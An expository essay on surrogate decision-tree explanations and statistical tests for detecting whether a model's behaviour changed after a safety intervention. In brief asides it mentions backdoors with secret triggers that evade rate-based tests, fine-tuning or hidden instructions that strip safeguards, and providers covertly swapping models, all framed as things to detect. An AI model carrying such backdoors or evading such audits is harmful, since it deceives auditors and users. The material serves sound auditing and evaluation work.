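# Can changes in surrogate explanations reveal real changes in a model's behavior?

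## Surrogate explanations and the argument from their differences

A surrogate explanation is a small, readable model that imitates a large, unreadable one. Many machine-learning models have thousands or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell how such a model treats its inputs by reading them. Instead, one can collect many of the model's outputs, fit something simple to them, such as a linear formula or a decision tree, and read that. The complicated model is the target model (also called the "black box", "oracle" or "teacher" in the literature). The simple one is a global surrogate if it covers the target model's whole range of inputs, and a local surrogate if it imitates the target model only near a single input. Local surrogates are more common in some applications, but Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate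 Models for Model Distillation* that they cannot explain how the model behaves in general.

A safety intervention is a deliberate change meant to make a model's behavior safer, such as fine-tuning a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests or constraining a medical risk score so that its errors fall more evenly across racial groups. Someone can fit one surrogate before the intervention and another after it, then compare the two. The differences may show what the intervention did, but that depends on several things that the two surrogates alone do not establish.

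### Growing a tree from a model's outputs

A decision tree is a flowchart. Each split in the tree is a question about one feature of the input, such as whether the patient is older than 50, and the answer determines which of two branches the input follows. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the output. The depth of a tree is the number of splits on the longest path from top to leaf, and a person can easily follow a tree of depth three or four.

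Researchers have distilled such trees from other models since at least the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik presented a program called TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They saw that one can run a trained network on any input, including inputs nobody has collected, and so generate unlimited examples for fitting the tree. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) give a cleaner version of the procedure in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, which works as follows.

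1. Sample inputs. Bastani and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the target model's training inputs and draw new inputs from it.
2. Run the target model on each sampled input and record its output. These outputs, and not the true answers, are the labels that the tree has to reproduce.
3. Fit the tree. Begin with a single leaf that holds the most common output, try every feature and threshold as a possible split, keep the split that best separates the outputs, and repeat at the new leaves until the tree reaches its size limit or no split helps.

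The split that "best separates" the outputs is the one with the largest gain, meaning the largest reduction in weighted Gini impurity. At any point in the tree, this impurity is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each output, all multiplied by the share of all inputs that reach that point. It is zero where all the outputs agree. A split's gain is the impurity before it minus the total impurity of its two branches. The algorithm is greedy, so it never goes back to check whether a worse first split would have allowed a better tree. Few ordinary training examples remain near the bottom of a tree, so Bastani and colleagues draw new inputs that satisfy all the conditions above the leaf in question. TREPAN does much the same, and considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing any split.

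Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the general aim as choosing, from some class of readable models, the surrogate g that minimizes L(g, h) + λR(g) for a target model h. Here L measures how badly g matches h, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. The analyst picks λ, or a depth limit that serves the same purpose. A surrogate therefore balances matching h against staying simple, and anyone comparing two surrogates should use the same balance for both.

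A surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which it gives the same output as its target. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on held-out test examples and got values from 85.7%, on a task of recognizing stretches of DNA called promoters, to 95.9%, on congressional voting records. Fidelity differs from accuracy, because a faithful surrogate of a bad model reproduces the model's mistakes. On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly and the tree 81.8%, while the two agreed on 94.1%.

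Fidelity measures only how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of making random forests (large collections of trees whose predictions are pooled) readable. The method with the strongest overall results on classification benchmarks was not the one that stayed closest to the forest's own use of variables in simulations. A surrogate can match a model's behavior while relying on different features, so fidelity can support claims about behavior, but claims about inner workings need other evidence.

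A surrogate depends partly on chance because it is fitted to sampled inputs. Fitting it again to the same target model with new samples or a new random seed, called a refit, can produce a visibly different tree. A surrogate diff is the difference between a surrogate fitted before a change to the target model and one fitted after it. Each difference between the two trees could come from the target model or from the fitting, and the trees alone are not enough to tell which.

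### A filter with two features

In a small invented example, a filter decides whether a chatbot answers or refuses a request. Its inputs are two yes/no features: whether the request is on a hazardous topic and whether it asks for instructions. Originally, the filter refuses only when both are true. After a safety intervention, it refuses every request on a hazardous topic.

| Kind of request | Share of all requests | Before | After |
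|---|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | 95% | answer | answer |
| Hazardous, no instructions asked | 4% | answer | refuse |
| Hazardous, instructions asked | 1% | refuse | refuse |

The intervention flips 4% of all outputs, which is four in five of those on hazardous topics.

We now distill a tree from the original filter, which refuses 1% of requests. The impurity at the top is 1 − 0.99² − 0.01² = 0.0198. A split on "hazardous topic" leaves one branch pure. The other branch receives 5% of requests, and the filter refuses one in five of them, so the remaining impurity is 0.05 × (1 − 0.8² − 0.2²) = 0.016. The gain is 0.0038. If requests for instructions are more common overall than hazardous topics, a split on "asks for instructions" would gain less, so the tree splits on "hazardous topic" first. A further split on "asks for instructions" in the hazardous branch removes the remaining 0.016. The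 resulting tree has a depth of two and three leaves, and it matches the filter exactly.

For the new filter, a single split on "hazardous topic" separates all refusals from all answers, so the fitting stops at depth one. The surrogate diff clearly shows that the question about instructions is gone. A reader would correctly conclude that the filter used to distinguish discussion of hazardous topics from requests for instructions and no longer does.

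This is an easy case, though, because it has only two features, the trees copy the filters perfectly, and we can check the trees against both filters' rules. The diabetes model from which Bastani and colleagues extracted their trees had 384 features.

### The argument, and who has relied on it

Researchers sometimes infer differences between models from differences between their explanations. Bastani and colleagues trained one random forest on patients from one healthcare provider and a second on patients from another, extracted a decision tree from each, and wrote that they could "immediately identify differences in how diagnoses were reported". They supported this interpretation with counts from the patient records. For instance, a diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose never appeared in explanations of forests trained on the first provider's patients, and 1% of those patients had the diagnosis,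 compared with 10% at the other provider. Most of the support for their interpretation comes from these counts, though the trees helped them decide what to check.

*ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning over explanations, has an example closer to a model update. The paper simulates retraining by splitting a standard income dataset in half and training a tree of depth three on each half with the same settings. Some of the rules describing what would change the first tree's prediction no longer hold in full for the second, and the paper takes this as the model's change becoming visible in its explanation. This is reasonable here because the models being explained are small trees and the rules come directly from them. The same inference would need more support if the rules came from a surrogate.

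Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) study a true intervention in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. They applied a bias-mitigation method to models that predict urinary tract infection in young children, major bleeding in patients on anticoagulants, and reoffending. They compared each model's feature rankings before and after the change, using SHAP, a method that credits each feature with a share of a prediction. SHAP rankings are not surrogate trees, but the comparison has the same structure. They found that enforcing fairness can significantly alter the rankings, sometimes differently for different racial groups.

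Written out for surrogates, with each step visible, the argument runs:

1. The surrogate fitted before the intervention differs from the one fitted after it.
2. The difference is larger than refitting alone produces.
3. The difference does not come from an arbitrary choice among surrogates that fit equally well.
4. The surrogates are faithful to their target models on the inputs where they differ.
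5. The intervention, and not something else that happened in the meantime, caused the change.

Therefore the intervention altered the model's behavior.

Readers can check only premise 1 by looking at the two trees. A side-by-side picture shows only that premise, which makes the picture more persuasive than it should be.

### Detection, description, attribution

The conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence: that the filter changed (detection), that it now refuses hazardous requests that ask for no instructions (description), and that the safety intervention caused the change (attribution).

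Climate scientists draw a similar distinction between detection and attribution. In the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, detection means showing that the climate has changed in a defined statistical sense, without giving a reason. A change counts as detected if internal variability, the climate's ordinary fluctuation, would be unlikely to produce it alone. For surrogates, the equivalent of internal variability is the refit baseline, the spread of surrogate diffs that an analyst gets by refitting to an unchanged target model. A diff within that spread is not evidence that the target model has changed.

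Detection requires premises 1 and 2 and a fixed fitting procedure, with the same sampling distribution, depth limit and software. Under these conditions, a surrogate depends only on the target model's outputs and on chance, so if chance cannot account for the diff, some outputs must have changed. Even a low-fidelity surrogate can reveal a change, just as a badly calibrated thermometer can still show that a room got warmer.

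Detecting a change in a model requires a comparison with the feature rankings produced when nothing has changed. Anderson and Visweswaran instead tested the correlation between old and new rankings against a null hypothesis of no correlation, and took a failure to reject it as a sign that the rankings differ. The urinary-infection data have only seven features, and with seven items even a rank correlation of 0.71 is not significant at the usual 5% level, so this test would count two rather similar rankings as different. The neural network certainly did change, since the share of infections it caught fell from 53% to about 1% after mitigation, but its outputs show this without a surrogate explanation.

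Finding no difference between two surrogates also proves little about whether the model changed. According to the IPCC, a real response can go undetected because it is weak relative to the variability or because the metric is insensitive to it. Both reasons apply to surrogates. For example, a surrogate limited to a single split comes out as "always answer" for both the original filter and a broken filter that never refuses.

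Describing the change correctly depends on premises 3 and 4. Suppose that another feature, such as the length of the request, would have served the first tree almost as well as "asks for instructions". Then a slight change in the target model could swap one feature for the other, and a reader would see a major new rule where little had happened. The comparison would have correctly detected a change but described it wrongly. Or suppose that the later tree errs on hazardous requests that don't ask for instructions. These are 4% of traffic, so the tree could get all of them wrong and still have a fidelity of 96%, even though they are exactly the requests that the intervention affected. A change can also be described without comparing two surrogates. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) fits a single tree to identify the people whose predictions the intervention changed.

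Attributing a change to a particular cause also requires premise 5. An update to a deployed model seldom contains only one change. A safety measure may come with new training data, a new random seed or a revised prompt. The IPCC notes that unequivocal attribution would require controlled experiments with the climate, which nobody can run. Model developers can run controlled experiments, since they can copy a model and treat the copies differently. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* with language models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. As a placebo, they fine-tuned a twin of the model in the same way on correct advice, to see whether fine-tuning itself would have shifted its behavior.

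Attributing a change to an intervention does not require describing the change. A developer with a good placebo may establish that an intervention changed a model without knowing what changed about it. Conversely, an auditor may describe precisely how this month's model differs from last month's without knowing which of a dozen changes was responsible. A safety report's claim that an intervention made the filter refuse all hazardous topics combines a detection, a description and an attribution. If the evidence for it is a pair of trees, the claim needs all five premises.

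## What counts as a real change in behavior

When people say a model has changed, they may mean one of four things. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may differ. It may give a different output on some input. Some behavior, such as refusing, may have become more or less common on a stated set of inputs. Or the model may compute the same output in a different way internally. Evidence for one of these changes is often not evidence for another.

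### Weights, outputs, rates and routes

A model's weights can change without changing its outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible token and then choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token. A small change to the weights shifts the scores slightly, but if the top token at each step was clearly ahead, it stays ahead and the text is the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, prove that on an input with a single top token, small weight changes become undetectable as the temperature approaches zero. Outputs can also change while the weights stay fixed, for example when someone edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. The chatbot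 Grok ran with modified system prompts in three incidents in 2025.

A model's outputs can change while the rate of a behavior stays the same. Suppose an update makes the filter from the earlier example answer the 1% of requests it used to refuse and refuse a different 1% that are harmless. The refusal rate is still 1%, but 2% of the outputs have flipped and the filter no longer protects anyone. A harder case is a backdoor, a hidden rule that alters the output only when the input contains a secret trigger. It changes the model without changing any rate measured on ordinary inputs.

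Two filters could take different internal routes and still treat every request identically. One could check for a hazardous topic first and for instructions second, and the other could check in the reverse order. Clear examples are harder to find among large models. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that route text through their components in different ways and found that they predict text about equally well. This doesn't show that the models behave identically, because two models can have the same average error and still make different predictions.

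A model's behavior is its outputs, so its behavior changes when it gives a different output on at least one input. Safety claims are usually about how often a model behaves a certain way on a stated set of inputs. An analyst fits a surrogate only to the model's outputs, so a difference between two surrogates can at best support claims about what the model outputs and how often.

### Measuring a difference in outputs

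For two deterministic models f and g, the disagreement rate is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution D, on which they give different outputs:

d(f, g) = Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)], with x drawn from D.

The disagreement rate depends heavily on the choice of D. The original filter and its safer successor disagree on 4% of all requests but 80% of hazardous ones. The rate of any behavior can't change by more than the disagreement rate. Refusals rose by the full 4 percentage points, from 1% to 5% of requests, because every flip went from answering to refusing. In the example where the filter swaps one group of refusals for another, the flips cancel out and the refusal rate stays the same.

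This definition doesn't work for models that sample their outputs, as most chatbots do. If a model refuses some request half the time, two runs on that request will differ half the time, even though the model hasn't changed. It is better to compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible output. One standard measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. If the chance of refusal goes from 50% to 70%, the distance is 0.2. When both models are deterministic, the average distance over inputs from D equals the disagreement rate, so this measure is a natural extension of the definition.

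But nobody can estimate the probability of every possible paragraph, so practical tests compare some summary of the text. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) give each output a score between 0 and 1 for a behavior such as toxicity. They count the model as changed if the score distributions differ by more than a chosen tolerance. This is close to what a safety team wants to know, but the test covers only behaviors that somebody has thought of and can score. Richter and colleagues say deception is still hard to score.

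### Model Equality Testing

Several tests compare two models' outputs without a surrogate. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether companies that host Meta's open Llama models serve the weights that Meta published. The same test can compare a model with its earlier version.

1. Choose the prompts. The main experiments used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens.
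2. Draw two samples of completions, one from each model, with the same settings. Gao and colleagues mostly used an average of 10 completions per prompt, or 250 from each model.
3. Measure how similar the completions are with a string kernel, a function that takes two strings and returns a similarity. Theirs counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token.
4. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two.
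5. Compute a p-value. Draw both samples from the reference model, compute the MMD, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these results that are at least as large as the real one. If it is below 0.05, reject the hypothesis that the models are the same.

Suppose a prompt has one-word outputs, and the old model refuses it half the time while the new one always refuses. Two outputs match half the time if both come from the old model, always if both come from the new model, and half the time if one comes from each. The MMD is therefore 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If both models refused half the time, it would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Step 5 serves the same purpose here as a refit baseline does for surrogates.

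Gao and colleagues first tried the test on pairs of models they knew to be different. Some models had quantized weights, which are stored at lower precision to save money, and others had a watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in the choice of words. The test's median power, its chance of catching a real difference, was 77.4%. It was much weaker against 16-bit versions of the models, which differ very little from the originals. When they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model at a single provider, it flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

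Their fine-tuning result is the most relevant to safety interventions. They trained a Llama model on programming examples and tested it on Wikipedia text, and the test had more than 50% power after only 42 training steps. Fine-tuning for one purpose evidently changes a model's outputs on unrelated text too. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests should therefore expect a test like this to reject equality even on harmless prompts, whether or not the refusals improved.

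The kernel determines which changes the test can find. Two different distributions can have an MMD of zero under the position-matching kernel, so it misses some changes. A kernel that records only whether an answer passes an automatic check would make the procedure test only whether accuracy changed. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found pairs of models with almost the same accuracy but a large MMD. In one pair, the first model wrote incorrect code and the second wrote gibberish.

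### Ranks, word counts and near-ties

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a model with a reference model using only one response per prompt from the model under test. They send it 100 prompts and draw 100 responses to each prompt from the reference model. For each token in a response, they find its position in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. The response's score is the average logarithm of these positions. They then rank the tested response's score among the 100 reference scores for the same prompt and express the rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks across all prompts should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of fit, measures how far they depart from an even spread.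 The method requires the reference model's token probabilities, which a developer comparing two versions of its own model has but an outside auditor of a closed model usually does not.

To measure power, Zhu and colleagues imagined a provider that secretly sends some fraction of requests to a substitute model, and averaged the power over all fractions from zero to one. For a version of Google's Gemma with 4-bit weights, the average was 0.39 for the rank test and 0.21 for the MMD test. For hidden instructions designed to remove a model's safeguards, it was always above 0.85 for the rank test and between 0.75 and 0.82 for the MMD test. Both tests used 100 responses from the model under test, well below the 250 that Gao and colleagues used, so the comparison shows which test does better with few responses.

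Simpler properties of text can also reveal a change if there is enough text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, computed features such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and compared their distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They mixed texts from two OpenAI models in slightly different proportions to see how small a difference they could detect. With 11,000 texts in each sample, word count revealed a difference of three percentage points 97% of the time but never revealed a difference of two points. With 22,000 texts, it revealed a difference of two points 84% of the time. Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm, so when they combined all the features, they divided the significance threshold by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction).

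The most sensitive of these black-box tests uses prompts for which a model's top two tokens are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the weights will usually put one of them ahead. To find such prompts, Chauvin and colleagues send random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. With five prompts and three new samples of each, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. They also watched 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model. Tracking the token probabilities themselves is more direct, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace, returned them. Tests this sensitive are good at showing that a model has changed,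 but the change may be of no interest to anyone if it only affects which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks after a meaningless prompt.

Repeating a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day will soon produce a false alarm. Richter and colleagues address this by treating the evidence as a bettor's wealth. The bettor starts with 1 and stakes it in each batch on the two models' scores being different. If the models are the same, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so an auditor can check after every batch and stop as soon as it does. In their experiments, the test used up to 2,000 samples and caught nearly 80% of even the mildest cases in which fine-tuning had removed a model's safety training. They note that it is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

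### When an unchanged model gives different outputs

A difference between the texts two versions of a model produce for the same prompt doesn't establish a real change in behavior, even at temperature zero, because one unchanged model can also produce different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes asking one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

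The cause is how servers do arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. One person's output therefore depends on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, its version took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes adding the same fix to SGLang, a program for serving language models.

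Small rounding errors matter mainly when the next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 vary significantly between runs, while those near 0 or 1 barely vary. Once one token differs, every later token can differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the whole chain of thought. The model's internal activations also vary, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines how this affects probes, which are small classifiers that take those activations as input.

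A raw disagreement rate between two versions is hard to interpret without knowing how often two runs of the old version disagree. In the Feynman experiment, the most common text appeared only 78 times in 1,000, so two runs of the same model would give different texts at least 92% of the time. A coarser output, such as whether the model refused, would be far more stable. Changing the hardware can also make a model appear to have changed. When Zhu and colleagues compared models with themselves on a different graphics card, the MMD test rejected equality in 8% to 14% of trials and the rank test in 6% to 9%. Both rates should have been about 5%.

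An auditor with more access can remove most of the randomness. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) have the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, and more than 98% of tokens then match exactly. They set the alarm threshold by running the correct model on every kind of hardware they consider acceptable. Their method distinguishes 4-bit models from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It checks whether a provider ran the model it promised, which is a narrower question than whether two versions behave alike.

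### No difference found, and differences too small to matter

Failing to reject equality does not show that two models are equal. The rank test and the MMD test both had detection rates between 0.04 and 0.09 on the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, hardly better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. An auditor who relied on either test would usually report no difference between models that do differ. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that no difference is detectable if the evaluation is small enough.

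An auditor can put an upper limit on how often two models differ. If two deterministic models agree on all of 300 randomly drawn requests, their disagreement rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. (At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 agreements in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) This limit may still be too loose for safety purposes. In the filter example, only 5% of requests are hazardous, so a 1% disagreement rate could mean that the filter changed its decision on a fifth of the hazardous ones. The auditor can address this by sampling hazardous requests separately and calculating a limit for them alone.

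For sampled outputs and average scores, the usual tool is an equivalence test. The analyst sets a margin in advance, the largest difference that would not matter, and runs two one-sided tests to rule out differences larger than the margin in either direction. If both succeed, the models are equivalent to within that margin. The result therefore depends on the margin chosen. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in prediction error, and all ten were at 0.03. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one, and leaves readers to judge whether it is small enough.

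Large samples create the opposite problem, because they make even trivial differences statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 percentage points, and the benchmark's declared margin was 10. In the clearest example, Zhu and colleagues tested a commercial endpoint for the model Mistral, and the MMD test rejected equality every time. This happened because the service left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

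That missing space was a real change in outputs and might have broken a program that reads the responses automatically, but nobody would call it a change in safety. Statistical significance alone cannot distinguish it from a change that matters. One way to do so is to set a tolerance, as Richter and colleagues did. They fine-tuned a Llama model on five sets of ordinary tasks and measured its toxicity. They detected all five changes every time when the tolerance was about as large as the effect of changing the sampling settings, and none when it was much larger. The models were the same in both cases, so whether they had "changed" depended partly on how large a difference the researchers chose to count. A team should make that choice before it sees the results, and should set any threshold on a safety metric in advance too.

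### What is left for a surrogate to add

A developer who can run both versions of a model does not need surrogates to check whether its outputs changed. Direct tests have a known false-alarm rate and use the outputs themselves, whereas a small tree discards most of the information in the outputs. For instance, testing a few hundred hazardous requests would immediately reveal the broken filter, which a developer could not distinguish from the original using a single-split tree.

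Direct tests help much less with locating a change or describing it. The MMD test produces one number, and Zhu and colleagues had to trace the missing space themselves. Guessing what changed from the cause is also risky. Dima and colleagues added a line to a Llama model's instructions saying that it was the "brightest and happiest" model ever, told it to ignore this, and had it write 3,000 book reviews. Their test easily detected a change in sentiment. Average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1, although anyone who knew about the added line would have guessed that the reviews became more cheerful.

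Reading the outputs that differ is probably the best method when there are only a few dozen. With thousands, a surrogate can help by condensing the differences into a rule about a region of inputs, such as "the filter now refuses hazardous requests that do not ask for instructions". An analyst might get this rule by comparing two surrogates or by fitting a single tree to the disagreements. Both methods need features that people can understand, so with free text somebody must first decide what counts as a hazardous topic.

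A rule of this kind is also easy to check against the models themselves. The analyst draws new inputs from inside and outside the region and measures how often the models disagree in each. For the filter, the rate would be 100% inside and zero outside. If the two rates were about the same, the rule would describe the change poorly, however clearly the two trees differed.

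## Why a surrogate changes when the model does not

Distilled trees often vary a great deal from one refit to the next, even when they all imitate the same target model about equally well. Retraining the target model can also change the trees, but here the target model stays fixed, and only the sampled inputs and the random seed change.

### How a near tie becomes a different tree

The original filter from the earlier example refuses only hazardous requests that ask for instructions. In that example, 5% of all requests are on hazardous topics. If 5.2% of all requests ask for instructions, a first split on "hazardous topic" has a gain of 0.0038, and one on "asks for instructions" has a gain of 0.0036. With unlimited samples, every tree would therefore begin with "hazardous topic".

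A tree fitted to 1,000 sampled requests begins with whichever of the two features is rarer in that sample. Every refused request has both features, so refusals make up a larger share of the smaller group, and splitting on the rarer feature separates refusals better. An average sample contains 50 hazardous requests and 52 requests for instructions, but the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about nine. About four refits in ten will therefore begin with "asks for instructions". Reducing that to one in twenty takes about 55,000 requests per sample.

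The greedy algorithm never revises its first split, and every later split depends on it. If the tree begins with "hazardous topic", its second split sorts the hazardous requests by whether they ask for instructions. If it begins with "asks for instructions", its second split sorts the requests for instructions by whether their topic is hazardous. The two trees differ at both splits, although here they compute the same function. Larger trees that begin with different splits usually produce different outputs too. The first split determines which inputs reach each later node, so the algorithm may choose different features there, and a depth limit may exclude a feature that the other tree used.

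Small errors also grow further down a tree. Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, describe how a slight shift in the first threshold changes the region in which the algorithm looks for the second split, which changes the region for the third, and so on. A small shift at the top can change which feature the tree uses just two levels down. The bottom of a tree is therefore its least reliable part, but people read that part to explain a single prediction.

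### Testing whether the same split would win again

An analyst can estimate how likely a split is to survive a refit. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, give a test for this and build it into the growing of the tree. They score each candidate split by the Gini impurity that remains after it:

g = 1 − a Σ pⱼ² − b Σ qⱼ²

Here a and b are the shares of the node's inputs that go left and right, and pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of output j in the left and right branches. The best split at each node has the lowest g.

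1. Draw n inputs that satisfy all the conditions above the node, and run the target model on them.
2. Compute g for every candidate split. Call the lowest value g₁ and the value for some rival split g₂.
3. Estimate the sampling variance of the gap g₂ − g₁. For large n the gap is approximately normal, with a variance of v/n, where v can be estimated from the same sample.
4. Compute the probability p that a new sample of the same size would put the rival ahead. The new gap differs from the old one by an error with variance 2v/n, because both samples are noisy. So p is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (g₂ − g₁)/√(2v/n).
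5. Add up p over all the rivals. If the sum is below a chosen tolerance α, accept the split. Otherwise, draw more inputs and try again.

The sum in step 5 is a Bonferroni bound on the chance that any rival would win. To keep the bound from being far too strict, Zhou and colleagues discard rivals that are clearly worse and consider only thresholds that would have come from the original training data.

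The test also shows how many more samples the node needs. Write Z_q for the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. The ratio in step 4 equals Z_p and grows with the square root of the sample size, so bringing p down to α takes about

n′ = n (Z_α / Z_p)²

samples. Suppose that with n = 1,000 there is a 30% chance that a new sample would reverse the choice, and we want to reduce this to 5%. Then Z_p = 0.524 and Z_α = 1.645. The ratio is 3.14 and its square is 9.84, so the node needs about 9,800 samples. The number rises steeply as the two splits get closer to a tie. If p is 0.45 at 1,000 samples, the node needs about 171,000, and if p is 0.49, it needs about 4.3 million.

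The observed gap is an estimate, so the procedure may need several rounds. If two splits are tied, no sample is large enough to separate them. Zhou and colleagues therefore cap the number of samples per node and, when the procedure reaches the cap, take whichever split is ahead. The tree may still contain splits chosen almost at random, so the nodes that reached the cap are worth recording.

### One forest, a hundred trees

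Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with five features, where the true pattern was almost a tree. They trained one random forest on 1,000 points, kept it fixed, and distilled a five-layer tree from it 100 times at each of three caps on samples per node: 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. All 100 trees had the same structure only at the largest cap. The two smaller caps produced several different structures, even though the setting was close to ideal.

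A fidelity score would not have revealed the problem. In companion runs with a newly trained forest each time, the trees agreed with their forests on about 95% of class labels, and raising the cap did little to improve this agreement. The 2024 journal version, also called *Approximation trees*, reports that on real data, too, the cap affects reproducibility but not accuracy or fidelity. An analyst who stops sampling once fidelity levels off will usually stop far too early to get a stable tree.

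Zhou and colleagues compared adaptive sampling with a more ordinary method on eight real datasets. For each dataset, they trained a forest of 200 trees and used each method to distill it into 100 six-layer surrogate trees. The ordinary method drew one sample, nine times as large as the training data, and used it for the whole tree. The adaptive method could draw up to 500,000 points at each node, with α set to 0.1.

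| Data | Different trees in 100 runs, one fixed-size sample | Different trees in 100 runs, adaptive sampling | Runs that gave the commonest tree, adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate-model crashes | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
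| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

On five of the eight datasets, the ordinary method never produced the same tree twice. Distilling one of those forests twice without changing it would therefore have produced a surrogate diff every time. Two trees counted as the same only if they had the same feature and threshold at every node, so many of the 100 trees may have differed only near the bottom. But a reader comparing two trees looks for these same differences in features and thresholds. Both methods agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of inputs or more, with no significant difference between them.

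The depression questionnaire shows how much artificial data a stable surrogate can require. It has 88 questions, and the aim was to replace it with a short series in which each answer determines the next question. With the most common tree, found in 86 of 100 runs, a patient answers at most five questions, and the result matches the forest's about 90% of the time. The data covered only 836 patients, but some splits needed half a million artificial ones before the choice became stable.

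Even a strict test at each node guarantees little about the whole tree. A six-layer tree can have 31 splits, and if each had a 90% chance of coming out the same, all 31 would match in only about 4% of runs. The actual results were much better because the bound in step 5 is conservative. For a large tree, it may be more realistic to rely on only the top few levels.

Zhou and colleagues point out that instability is less of a problem when the tree replaces the model. If a clinic uses the five-question tree to screen patients, the tree correctly explains the clinic's decisions, even if chance partly determined its shape. But a tree used to learn about the forest has to be reproducible, and every tree in a surrogate diff is used that way.

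### Other surrogates, and SHAP

Bastani and colleagues measured stability by extracting ten trees from the diabetes model described earlier and computing, for each pair of trees, the share of corresponding nodes that had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% of nodes matched on average, compared with 22% for an older method that gets few samples near the bottom of the tree. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%, so on average a third of the nodes still differed between two trees of the same model.

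They also prove that, as the sample grows, their trees converge to the tree that the greedy algorithm would build from unlimited data. The proof assumes that no two splits are exactly tied. They reasonably consider exact ties very unlikely in practice, but a near tie satisfies the assumption and can still require millions of samples to tell the two splits apart. Their definition of convergence also requires only that the extracted tree agree with the ideal one on nearly all inputs, which doesn't guarantee that it has the same splits.

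Lu and Lee prove that a single split converges if there is one best split, and show that it keeps switching between the candidates if there are several. They therefore repeat each split about 100 times on fresh samples and use the most common result. In their main simulation, the same feature was chosen every time at eight of nine splits and 97% of the time at the ninth. This is less impressive because the data had only two features. Using the most common result also hides near-ties, because a split that won 51 of 100 votes looks the same in the finished tree as one that won all 100. Printing the vote share next to each split would fix this without extra computation.

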